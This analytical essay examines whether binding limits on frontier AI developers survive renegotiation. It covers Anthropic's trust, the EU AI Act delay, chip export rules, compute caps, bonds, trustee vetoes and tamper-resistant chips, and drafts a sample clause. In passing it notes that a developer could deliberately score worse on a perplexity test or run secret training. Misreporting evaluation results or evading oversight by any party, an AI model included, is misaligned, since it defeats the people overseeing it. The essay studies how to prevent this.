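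News reports usually say that the trust appoints four of the seven directors. The Associated Press, in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, explains that the fourth is less secure because the board's nominating committee must consent to that director's appointment or removal. The founders will probably control the committee. If the trustees and the founders disagreed about a release, the trustees could replace only three directors on their own authority, one short of a majority. The trust can also be slow to use its powers. Early in October, according to loops, one of its four seats was empty, so its appointees held three of six votes, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

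*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports, citing the prospectus, that the trustees have no say in daily management or strategy. They act by choosing directors and giving advice. Kevin Frazier, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, had not seen any explicit rule that the board must decide whether to release a dangerous model. If the trustees objected to a release, they might therefore have to replace directors, who would then have to overrule management, and the company can release a model faster than that.

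NPR reports that any one of the seven co-founders can now block the trust's dissolution. Outside investors therefore cannot remove it, however many shares they buy. Going public strengthened the commitment against those investors but weakened it against the founders. To dissolve the trust, the founders once needed a large and growing majority of the other owners. Now all seven must agree, and they need a simple majority.

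How much the second vote adds depends on whose votes count, because the founders would win automatically if they could count their own 50.1%. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, since employees hold special voting shares for certain decisions. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR much the same, and gave the example of a dispute over delaying a very advanced model for a few months of extra tests.

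The employees are therefore the group to watch, as they were at OpenAI in 2023. Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion of its shares, an average of about $44 million each, and each co-founder's stake is worth more than $20 billion. If a delay lowered the share price by 5%, employees would together lose nearly $12 billion and each founder would lose at least $1 billion. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which would reduce their personal losses. Many employees also joined because of the company's reputation for safety, and investors showed no sign of punishing its latest delay. Still, the people who could remove the trust are among those who would lose most from a costly safety decision.

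Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told NPR that agreement between the trust and the founders had helped Anthropic hold back its Mythos model for several months, at a time when they felt they were ahead. The trust has not had to act against the founders in public, so its record is little evidence of what would happen if they disagreed.

According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), the prospectus also says that once most co-founders have left and their special share has gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which makes it slower for a new owner to replace them. If the trust's shares go, directors must still follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. That purpose is much easier to satisfy than a trustee with a vote, because the law requires directors to balance it against the interests of shareholders and other people the company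 affects, but largely lets them decide how.

New shareholders can hardly complain that Anthropic changed the terms, because the first pages of its prospectus described the founders' share and the trust, and buyers who disliked either could pay less. In that sense, the structure of November 2026 is a new commitment, which Anthropic made before it received the $81 billion. The public had no such choice when the founders' share was added between drafts.

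### Laws that changed after companies had invested

A legislature can revise a law without asking the companies bound by it, but its members must agree on the change, and the old law applies until they do.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or decide who gets credit, to manage risks, keep records and provide for human oversight. These duties were to start on 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties would have applied.

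Strict rules were due to take effect by default on a set date, so those who wanted a delay had to win over both the European Parliament and the member states before then. Companies got an extra 16 months and gave up nothing in return. The legislators who agreed to the delay got a ban in the same law, starting in December 2026, on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

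The official reason for the delay was that Europe's standards bodies had not finished the technical standards for showing compliance, and many governments had not set up their supervisory authorities. This resembles firms escaping an environmental rule because nobody has bought the equipment to comply with it. Companies help write the standards, but the delay had other causes too, and they need not have caused it deliberately. The European Commission had proposed tying the start date to the completion of the standards, with a final deadline. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead, which reduce the benefit of finishing the standards late.

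The wording of the high-risk duties is mostly unchanged, but whether they serve their purpose will depend on whether the EU keeps to the new dates. The postponement did not affect the separate duties for developers of the most capable general models, which had applied since August 2025. Those duties are closer to what most safety pledges cover, so the delay is weak evidence of whether Europe has become more lenient towards frontier developers.

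Governments have also tightened limits after companies invested. In October 2023 the United States restricted exports of powerful AI chips to China. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the new limits and made it in large numbers. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the H20 to China as well. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion of inventory and supplier orders because few buyers outside China wanted the weaker chip.

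That write-off is a clear example of sunk capital in a specific asset. Nvidia had complied with the first limit, which left it with goods that had buyers in only one market. The government broke no contract, since it had never promised to keep the limit unchanged.

In August 2025 the American government agreed to grant licences in return for 15% of the revenue from H20 sales to China. That would have been $1.2 billion on the $8 billion of sales that Nvidia had expected to lose in a single quarter. Few of the sales took place, because the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying the chip. Lawyers also questioned the payment, because the American constitution forbids taxes on exports. The limit and the price of escaping it were both unusually visible, but a payment to the American treasury does nothing to slow China's military use of AI, which was the limit's purpose.

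Texas has taken a different approach to companies that have already built. A 2025 state law lets the grid operator cut off large electricity users in an emergency, but only those that connect after the end of that year, so existing users kept the terms under which they had invested. In August 2026 the state went further and paused data-centre connections.

The cost of such a pause depends on how much the developer has already spent. At an interest rate of 8%, a developer with a finished $10 billion data centre and no electricity loses about $67 million a month in interest alone. One that has only bought $50 million of land loses about $330,000. Although the same rule applies to both, the first is far more likely to offer the state something in return for an exemption, such as building its own power station.

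### Did these limits hold better than pledges?

| Limit | What applied without agreement | Who had to consent to a change | What they received | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's profit cap | The cap | The nonprofit and investors, with two attorneys general able to object | 26% of the business for the nonprofit | The cap as a default, but little of its purpose |
| OpenAI's nonprofit control | The nonprofit's control | The same | Written powers over directors and releases | The purpose, on paper |
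| Microsoft's exclusion from AGI | OpenAI's board could end Microsoft's access | Both companies | Shares and a longer licence for Microsoft, more freedom for OpenAI | The clause as a default until 2025 |
| Anthropic's military restrictions | The restrictions | Anthropic and the Defense Department | Nothing, as they did not agree | The wording, without the customer |
| Anthropic's trust | The trust's powers | Since the flotation, all seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders | No dissolution so far | The trust, with a less secure majority |
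| Europe's high-risk duties | Duties from August 2026 | The European Parliament and member states | New bans on abusive images | The duties, but later |
| American limits on the H20 | No exports without a licence | The American government | A promised 15% of sales | Little, as licences became available for money |

Most of these limits changed even though they were legally binding, but changing them required more than changing the pledges did. OpenAI stopped providing for its Superalignment team without compensating anyone, and Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause by publishing a new version of its policy. To remove its profit cap, OpenAI negotiated for almost a year and gave its nonprofit a stake worth about $130 billion at the time. It also had to abandon its first plan because officials who were not party to the investment could object.

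The attorneys general's role is the best argument for binding limits in this record. They represented people outside the deal, and the terms moved in those people's favour. No such official protected the Microsoft clause, which let the nonprofit withhold the most advanced models from Microsoft. That power disappeared once both companies preferred other terms, although it was the part of the contract that mattered most to everyone else.

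Breaches of legal limits played almost no part in these cases, and no company openly exceeded a limit and challenged anyone to enforce it. The only act a court found unlawful was the government's designation of Anthropic, which punished the company for keeping its terms.

Seven cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and like the record of pledges, they leave out limits that everyone kept without publicity. Unlike the pledges, most of them concern ownership, profits, customers or exports. Only one, the old restriction on Microsoft, capped the computing power that a company could use for training. No frontier developer has yet had to choose between obeying a binding safety limit on its training and using the data centres it has paid for.

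## How could a compute or deployment limit be written to survive renegotiation?

The compute cap in the data-centre example can fail in four ways. The developer and the government may agree to lift it and leave people elsewhere with the risk. The developer may ignore it once customers depend on the site. The government may tighten it after construction because the developer can no longer leave. The cap may turn out to be wrong, with nobody able to change it. A good design has to prevent the first three failures without causing the fourth. These ratings of the main devices are rough judgments.

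| Device | Loosening by consent, at others' expense | Loosening by breach | Opportunistic tightening | Change when the evidence warrants it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on installed capacity | No effect | Helps | Helps a little, as less capital is exposed | Slow, as new capacity takes months to build |
| Permits for each stage of building | No effect | Helps early on | Helps early on | Helps |
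| Bond or escrow | Helps if an outsider holds the money | Helps | Helps only if the government posts one too | No effect |
| Compensation for tightening | No effect | No effect | Helps | Helps if the government can pay |
| Threshold tied to measured risk | Helps if an outsider does the measuring | No effect | Helps if an outsider does the measuring | Helps |
| Review dates and escape clauses | Can hurt | Helps in a crisis | Can hurt | Helps |
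| Consent by an outside party | Helps | No effect | Helps if tightening needs consent too | Slows it |
| Penalty paid to the victim | No effect | Helps | Can hurt, by rewarding false accusations | No effect |

### Limiting what a developer owns

A limit on installed capacity gives inspectors more warning than a limit on use, because a developer without idle chips has to build before it can cheat. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned for a one-gigawatt data centre would take 12 months (Finke, 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*).

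*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out a draft treaty that combines both kinds of limit. The institute wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it at a monitored site.

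The ownership limit makes the training limit much harder to evade. If an H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. They could reach 10²² FLOP in about 18 days, so small secret runs would still be possible.

Better algorithms weaken both limits. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, both from 2025, each used four to five times the computing power at which the ban starts, but later models trained below that threshold could well surpass them. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to restrict research on algorithms, which inspectors would find much harder to monitor than chips.

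The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would also be easy to loosen. The United States and China would be the first members of the council that governs it, and the thresholds could change after it took effect. Scher and colleagues want few parties to have a say in changes so that those parties can respond quickly. But the two governments with the most AI capital could then raise the limit without the consent of other countries that bear the risk.

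### Permits, bonds and compensation

A government can also control how much capital a developer sinks at once. Suppose it lets the developer build the $10 billion data centre in four equal stages, with a new permit for each. Each stage brings a profit of $750 million under the cap, and exceeding the cap adds $1.25 billion for each stage already built. The government's only penalty for a breach is to refuse further permits.

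After the first stage, a breach gains the developer 12.5 but costs it 22.5 in profit from the other three stages, so it complies. After the second, a breach gains 25 and costs only 15, so the threat no longer deters it. The developer also has less protection from the government as it builds more. If the government seized the whole quasi-rent after one stage, the developer would be 15 worse off than if it had never built, compared with 60 after all four. The government could regain some leverage by also requiring permits for replacement chips.

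A bond can deter breaches after construction is finished. The developer would gain 50 from ignoring the cap over ten years, or 5 a year. If inspectors have a 50% chance each year of finding a breach, any bond above 10 makes cheating unprofitable. Slower inspection requires a larger bond, and deterring a secret training run may require a far larger one because the developer can gain the run's whole value within weeks.

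The government should receive the forfeited money because that gives it a reason to enforce the penalty, and it can do so without closing the site. But a government that gains from a breach may be tempted to invent one, so someone else has to decide whether a breach occurred. In an agreement between states, the victim could receive part of the violator's chip allowance for a year. That would reward enforcement, as the earlier theory requires, but it would also give the victim more of the computing power the agreement is meant to restrain. A cash payment would be safer if the violator could be made to pay it.

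Compensation protects the developer against opportunistic tightening, because a government that must pay 30 for the tighter cap will impose it only after bad news, as with the option described earlier.

But promising full compensation can encourage overbuilding. Suppose extra equipment costs 10 and would earn 12 under the original cap but nothing under the tighter one. If there is a one-third chance that bad news triggers the tighter cap, the equipment would earn 8 on average, so the developer should not buy it. If the government promises to replace all lost earnings, the developer gets 12 either way and buys it. A payment fixed at signing avoids this, because buying extra equipment does not increase the payment.

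The government also needs money to make these payments. It could collect 10 from each site in advance, which would be enough on average if each site had a one-third chance of being owed 30. But evidence that AI is dangerous would probably affect many sites at once. If it affected all of ten sites, the government would have collected 100 and would owe 300, so it would have to find the other 200 or leave the limits as they were.

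### Thresholds that move with the risk

If a threshold follows measured risk, the limit can change without a new bargain. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed basing shared limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text or code, called a token. His essay uses its logarithm,

L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ,

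where N is the number of tokens in the test and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it. A lower L means better predictions.

OpenAI measures this on a fixed set of its own code that it keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began solving math problems that had been open for years. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the later model.

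Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before passing it, with further limits to follow. They might have to develop a replacement for current methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. He expects new capabilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know which ones. He also thinks AI could help produce rapid advances in pretraining as early as 2027, faster than monitoring could improve.

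Unlike a compute cap, a limit of this kind would also constrain a developer that found a better algorithm. A METR researcher quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, makes this point, though he is unsure that perplexity is the right measure. Pachocki himself lists four difficulties, as reported in Mint's *What is perplexity metric*:

- Developers use different test sets and training data, so their scores are hard to compare.
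- The score does not correspond to any particular task or danger.
- Step-by-step reasoning makes a model much more capable without improving its score.
- Nobody knows the lowest possible score, and small improvements may matter more as models approach it.

Because of the third difficulty, a developer near the limit could take the obvious way around it and spend its computing power on training after pretraining. A developer could also make its model do worse on the test set, so an independent evaluator would need to check the score on text the developer had not seen.

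The proposal's weakest point is who decides that developers may pass a limit. Several developers may have bought chips for the next model by the time they reach it, and all would gain from accepting a weak monitoring method. Finke expects companies to work hard to meet such a condition, whether or not they meet its purpose. If only developers vote, the threshold could fail the first test while appearing to work as written. OpenAI's later statement of 30 November proposed tiers of capability, with proof of safety required before each step up, but according to UA.News it did not explain what governments would do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

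### Review dates, escape clauses and exits

Barbara Koremenos's 2001 article *Loosening the Ties that Bind* argues that governments unsure how an agreement will divide its benefits can sign for a limited time, learn from experience and then renegotiate. Her main case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which ran for 25 years before its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. She expects governments to use this method only when the uncertainty is large enough to justify the burden of renegotiating.

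Finke reviews how arms and environmental treaties end and finds none that specifies particular conditions under which the whole treaty lapses. For AI, he recommends a fixed period of restraint. A new organisation, set up at the start, would then specify the conditions for loosening the limit. He prefers raising the limit in gradual steps to setting a single end date.

Finke acknowledges that, under a fixed period, developers who expect the limit to expire can prepare for that day. If they buy chips in advance, that idle capital makes the limit harder to renew. Lobbyists also know when to apply pressure. It would be safer for the old terms to continue after a review unless the parties agreed on new ones. Whoever wanted a change would then have to offer something for it, as with Harstad's tough initial limit.

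An escape clause lets one party temporarily suspend a limit without ending the agreement. Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner showed in the 2001 article *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* that such clauses can help trade agreements survive sudden political pressure at home, provided that countries face a penalty for using them.

In the earlier example of two rival states, a state with idle chips gains 2 in an ordinary year by racing alone. Suppose it would gain 6 during a wave of cyberattacks. If it must pay its rival 3 to use the escape clause, it will do so in the crisis but not in an ordinary year, so nobody needs to verify that the crisis was real. The payment covers the 3 that the rival loses, so the rival has no reason to retaliate. If the price were 1, the state would use the clause even in ordinary years, and if it were 7, the state wouldn't use it even in a crisis.

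An escape clause like those in trade agreements suits limits on how much a developer runs existing models better than limits on training. A government can remove a temporary tariff, but nobody can take back a dangerous model after someone has stolen or released it.

Withdrawal releases a state from the agreement altogether. Finke would allow it in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He has in mind a state outside the agreement that acquires enough chips to match the leading members and starts to build, and he bases the notice period on the fastest construction time. Four months is shorter than about 72% of the notice periods in a set of 86 international agreements. The notice would give a leader in Gan's model some warning before its response window began, but a member with idle chips could use those four months to prepare to race.

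The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties already lets parties end a treaty if they all consent. A fundamental change that nobody foresaw can also justify withdrawal, but only if the old circumstances were essential to the parties' consent and the change radically transforms their remaining obligations. Members can disagree for decades about whether a withdrawal is valid, as they have over North Korea's from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A short list of observable events that permit withdrawal, such as a non-member holding a specified quantity of chips, would leave less to argue about.

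### An outsider who can refuse

None of these devices stops the developer and the government from agreeing to abandon them. In the earlier example, lifting the cap after good news gains the two sides 25 jointly but causes harm of 30 in other countries. If lifting the cap required the consent of a trustee for those countries, the trustee would ask for at least 30, so the cap would stay. If the harm abroad were only 10, the two sides could compensate the trustee and still gain. The attorneys general had a similar role when OpenAI restructured.

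A trustee with a veto may demand most of the gain from renegotiation for itself, or come to depend on the industry it is supposed to check. If it must also approve tighter limits, it can delay an urgent response. Drafters can avoid that delay by requiring the trustee's consent only for loosening, and can use compensation to protect the developer from tightening.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) argues that control means someone can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop it in time, and is accountable for failing to do so. It says that in most AI companies an outsider can ask questions, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. It proposes starting by publishing who can stop a model and whether anyone has used or tested that power, which one company can do alone. A contract would later give an outsider the power to stop development, and a law would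 make that power permanent.

The first step would help outsiders tell whether a role carries real power or is only a title, but it would not stop the parties from agreeing to loosen the limit. Rosenbacke and colleagues also claim that the capital already invested will prevent companies from slowing down. The pauses of 2026 are evidence against that claim as stated, though none was long enough to show what investors would tolerate.

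Some of the outsider's power could be built into the chips. *Part III* of Aarne and Petrie's (2025) series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees describes AI chips with a second, tamper-resistant processor that can prove what the chip has been doing and enforce rules on what it does next. In their design, changes to those rules rely on consensus among approvers, updates expire, and a baseline set of rules remains as a fallback. If the baseline were the original cap, that cap would apply automatically when the parties failed to agree, and a developer could not simply ignore it once its customers had become dependent.

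Rival governments would need to trust the hardware. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could supply one of two processors, with the chip locking itself if their outputs did not match. They also want inspectors to test a random sample of finished chips. If inspectors test one in every 1,000, they have a 63% chance of catching at least one chip from a compromised batch of 1,000, and about a 99% chance with a batch of 5,000. Sampling would therefore help against a large secret training programme, but much less against someone who needed to compromise only one chip to steal a model.

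Chips without these processors would remain in use for years, so the limit would also need a register of existing chips. If one government could change the rules alone, the hardware would make hold-up easier, just as the power to collect large fines would. Who must approve rule changes therefore matters as much as the processor. If all the approvers gain from a looser rule, they can adopt it, and the hardware would not prevent it.

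### Should the limits be law?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei proposed five principles for legislation on frontier AI. He still opposes a complete pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, but he argues that the industry must slow down enough to develop it safely. He argues that this requires a law because nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves, and only legal duties would bind those unwilling to volunteer.

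Mynavi News and UA.News describe the principles in detail:

- Companies would assess risks before they started training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release, and would publish serious incidents.
- A government agency or licensed outsiders would test and audit models. The authorities could block a release, or even internal training and use, if the risk to society were unacceptable.
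- Independent evaluators would have access similar to an employee's.
- A much more capable model could not help to improve its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend the wait.
- The law would either cap the computing power used to advance AI capabilities or block models that reached a given capability without matching safeguards. Amodei prefers the second option and would let an agency set the thresholds.

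The waiting period is the easiest of these to write down because it is a number of days, but it is harder to define what counts as improving a successor. Safety work would be exempt, and Tech Trenches objects that under Anthropic's own 14-day version, the company decides what qualifies. An evaluator inside the company could check those decisions. The fifth principle allows the limit to change with the evidence, but if an agency can tighten it without paying compensation, developers have reason to fear opportunistic tightening.

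Mowshowitz supports the principles but doubts that the first two would have much effect. A company could write a risk report that met the legal requirements but revealed little, and an audit matters only if a bad result has consequences. He agrees with Amodei that federal law should leave states free to set stricter rules, and that compliance should not protect a company from liability when its carelessness causes harm. Both provisions would make it harder for a company to loosen the limit by persuading one legislature.

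A common objection is that the leading companies would gain from such laws. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan account of the essay, the startup founder Brivael Le Pogam warns that companies with large legal teams would write the rules and shut out their rivals. He adds that Amodei offers no way to control the officials who would have the power to stop AI. UA.News reports that a draft bill Anthropic had promoted in Congress leaked in October, and that one of the company's lobbyists then promised revisions. It also reports the economist Alex Tabarrok's reply that industries usually capture regulators slowly and out of sight, whereas the public is watching the AI debate and mostly distrusts the companies.

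The objection has merit even if Amodei is sincere. Compliance costs of $50 million a year would take 0.1% of revenue from a company that earned $50 billion and half from one that earned $100 million. A law that covered only frontier models would not affect the smaller company until it tried to catch up. The leaders would gain most if the law exempted models they had already trained, because newcomers would then face a limit that the leaders had already exceeded. Applying the same safety standard to existing models would remove that advantage.

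Incumbents that profit from a limit also have a reason to defend it, so it may last longer. But they would defend any limit that keeps rivals out, whether or not it makes AI safer. An agency's funding and appointments should not depend on incumbents, and smaller companies need an affordable way to appeal its decisions.

### A sample clause

The following clause for the $10 billion data centre combines several of the devices. It involves two outsiders. Other affected countries appoint a trustee to represent people who bear the risk but take no part in the negotiation. The developer and the government each pay half of an inspector's fee, and the inspector reports to both of them and to the trustee.

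1. Limit. The developer may install at most 100 units of AI computing capacity, counting chips that are switched off or in storage. It needs a permit for each quarter of this capacity, which the government grants once the inspector has tested the meters.
2. Lifting the limit. The developer, the government and the trustee may lift the limit together. The developer then pays $4 billion, which the government and the trustee divide by agreement.
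3. Lowering the limit. The government or the trustee may lower the limit to 70 units at any time by paying the developer $3 billion. A tax or rule aimed at this site counts as lowering the limit.
4. Breach. The developer deposits $3 billion with the trustee. If the inspector finds capacity above the limit, the government receives the deposit. The developer must remove the excess and make a new deposit within 30 days.
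5. Emergency stop. The inspector may stop any training run for up to 30 days, and must test this power every year.
6. Review. The parties review the unit of measurement every two years. The existing terms continue unless all three agree to change them. If the developer and the government abandon this clause without the trustee, the trustee keeps the deposit.

Suppose test results are good, and lifting the limit would be worth 50 to the developer but cause the public a loss of 25. If lifting it also causes harm of 10 in other countries, the payment of 40 covers both losses, so all three parties can agree. If the harm abroad is 30, the total loss is 55 and the trustee refuses.

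After bad news, the government can lower the limit on its own by paying 30. If most of the danger is abroad, the government may not think this is worth the money, but the trustee can pay instead. The trustee could use its share of earlier payments or ask the countries it represents for the money.

Suppose the developer secretly installs extra chips. It gains 5 in a year and has a 50% chance of losing its deposit of 30, so the expected loss is 15. The government collects the deposit if the inspector finds the chips, so it has no reason to forgive the breach.

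| Event | Terms that change | Who must agree | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good news, harm of 10 abroad | The limit goes | Developer, government and trustee | Developer pays $4 billion |
| Good news, harm of 30 abroad | None | The trustee refuses | None |
| Bad news | The limit falls to 70 units | Government or trustee alone | Whoever lowers it pays $3 billion |
| Secret breach found | None, and the extra chips go | Nobody, once the inspector reports it | Developer loses $3 billion |

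The deposit also discourages the developer and the government from dropping the trustee, because their joint gain from lifting the limit after good news is 25, less than the 30 they would forfeit. If the limit came to cost them 40, they would abandon the clause and lose the deposit. A statute that required the trustee's signature, or chips that needed its approval, would be harder to escape. If the developer borrows at two percentage points more than the deposit earns, the deposit costs it $60 million a year. Over ten years that comes to $600 million, a fifth of its expected $3 billion profit.

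The clause would need changes before two states could use it. No court could make either state pay, so they would have to place assets with a third country, or rely on chips that enforce the limit and on penalties the injured state would want to impose. The clause also lets the developer divide its 100 units between products and safety research as it likes, so safety researchers could end up short of compute, as they did at OpenAI.

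### When rigidity is dangerous

A limit that is hard to change can cause harm if it is too loose from the start or holds back research that would make AI safer. Finke also warns that a state is more likely to break an agreement that leaves it too little freedom to reconsider. The sample clause partly addresses these concerns by making the limit easier to lower than to raise, since lowering it takes one decision and a payment, while raising it takes three signatures.

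Whether that delay is worthwhile depends on how reliable the tests are. If the good news is accurate, keeping the cap means the developer and the public forgo a joint gain of 25. If the tests have missed a danger, lifting the cap would make the developer gain 50 and the public lose 130, a joint loss of 80. Lifting it therefore makes sense only if the chance that the tests are wrong is below about 24%. A slow procedure protects people when the tests are poor, but becomes harder to justify as they improve. The parties could agree in advance to drop the trustee's veto once independent evaluators had shown that their tests met a stated error rate.

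A harder problem is that the trustee's veto could keep the safer developer behind if a foreign rival outside the agreement is about to overtake it. Finke's right to withdraw would solve this, but it would also let a government leave whenever it could point to a rival, and competition has been a common reason for loosening pledges. Before a government withdraws, the inspector could be asked to confirm that the rival has enough chips to exceed the limit, but that check would miss a rival that caught up with better algorithms.

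The clause also provides only one lower limit, but some discoveries might require closing the site. The emergency stop gives the parties 30 days to negotiate, during which the developer can hold out for a high price. A government that believes a disaster is close will probably act without an agreement and leave a court to settle the compensation later. The contract should provide for this and base the compensation on what the site could safely have earned, so that the developer gains nothing by delaying.
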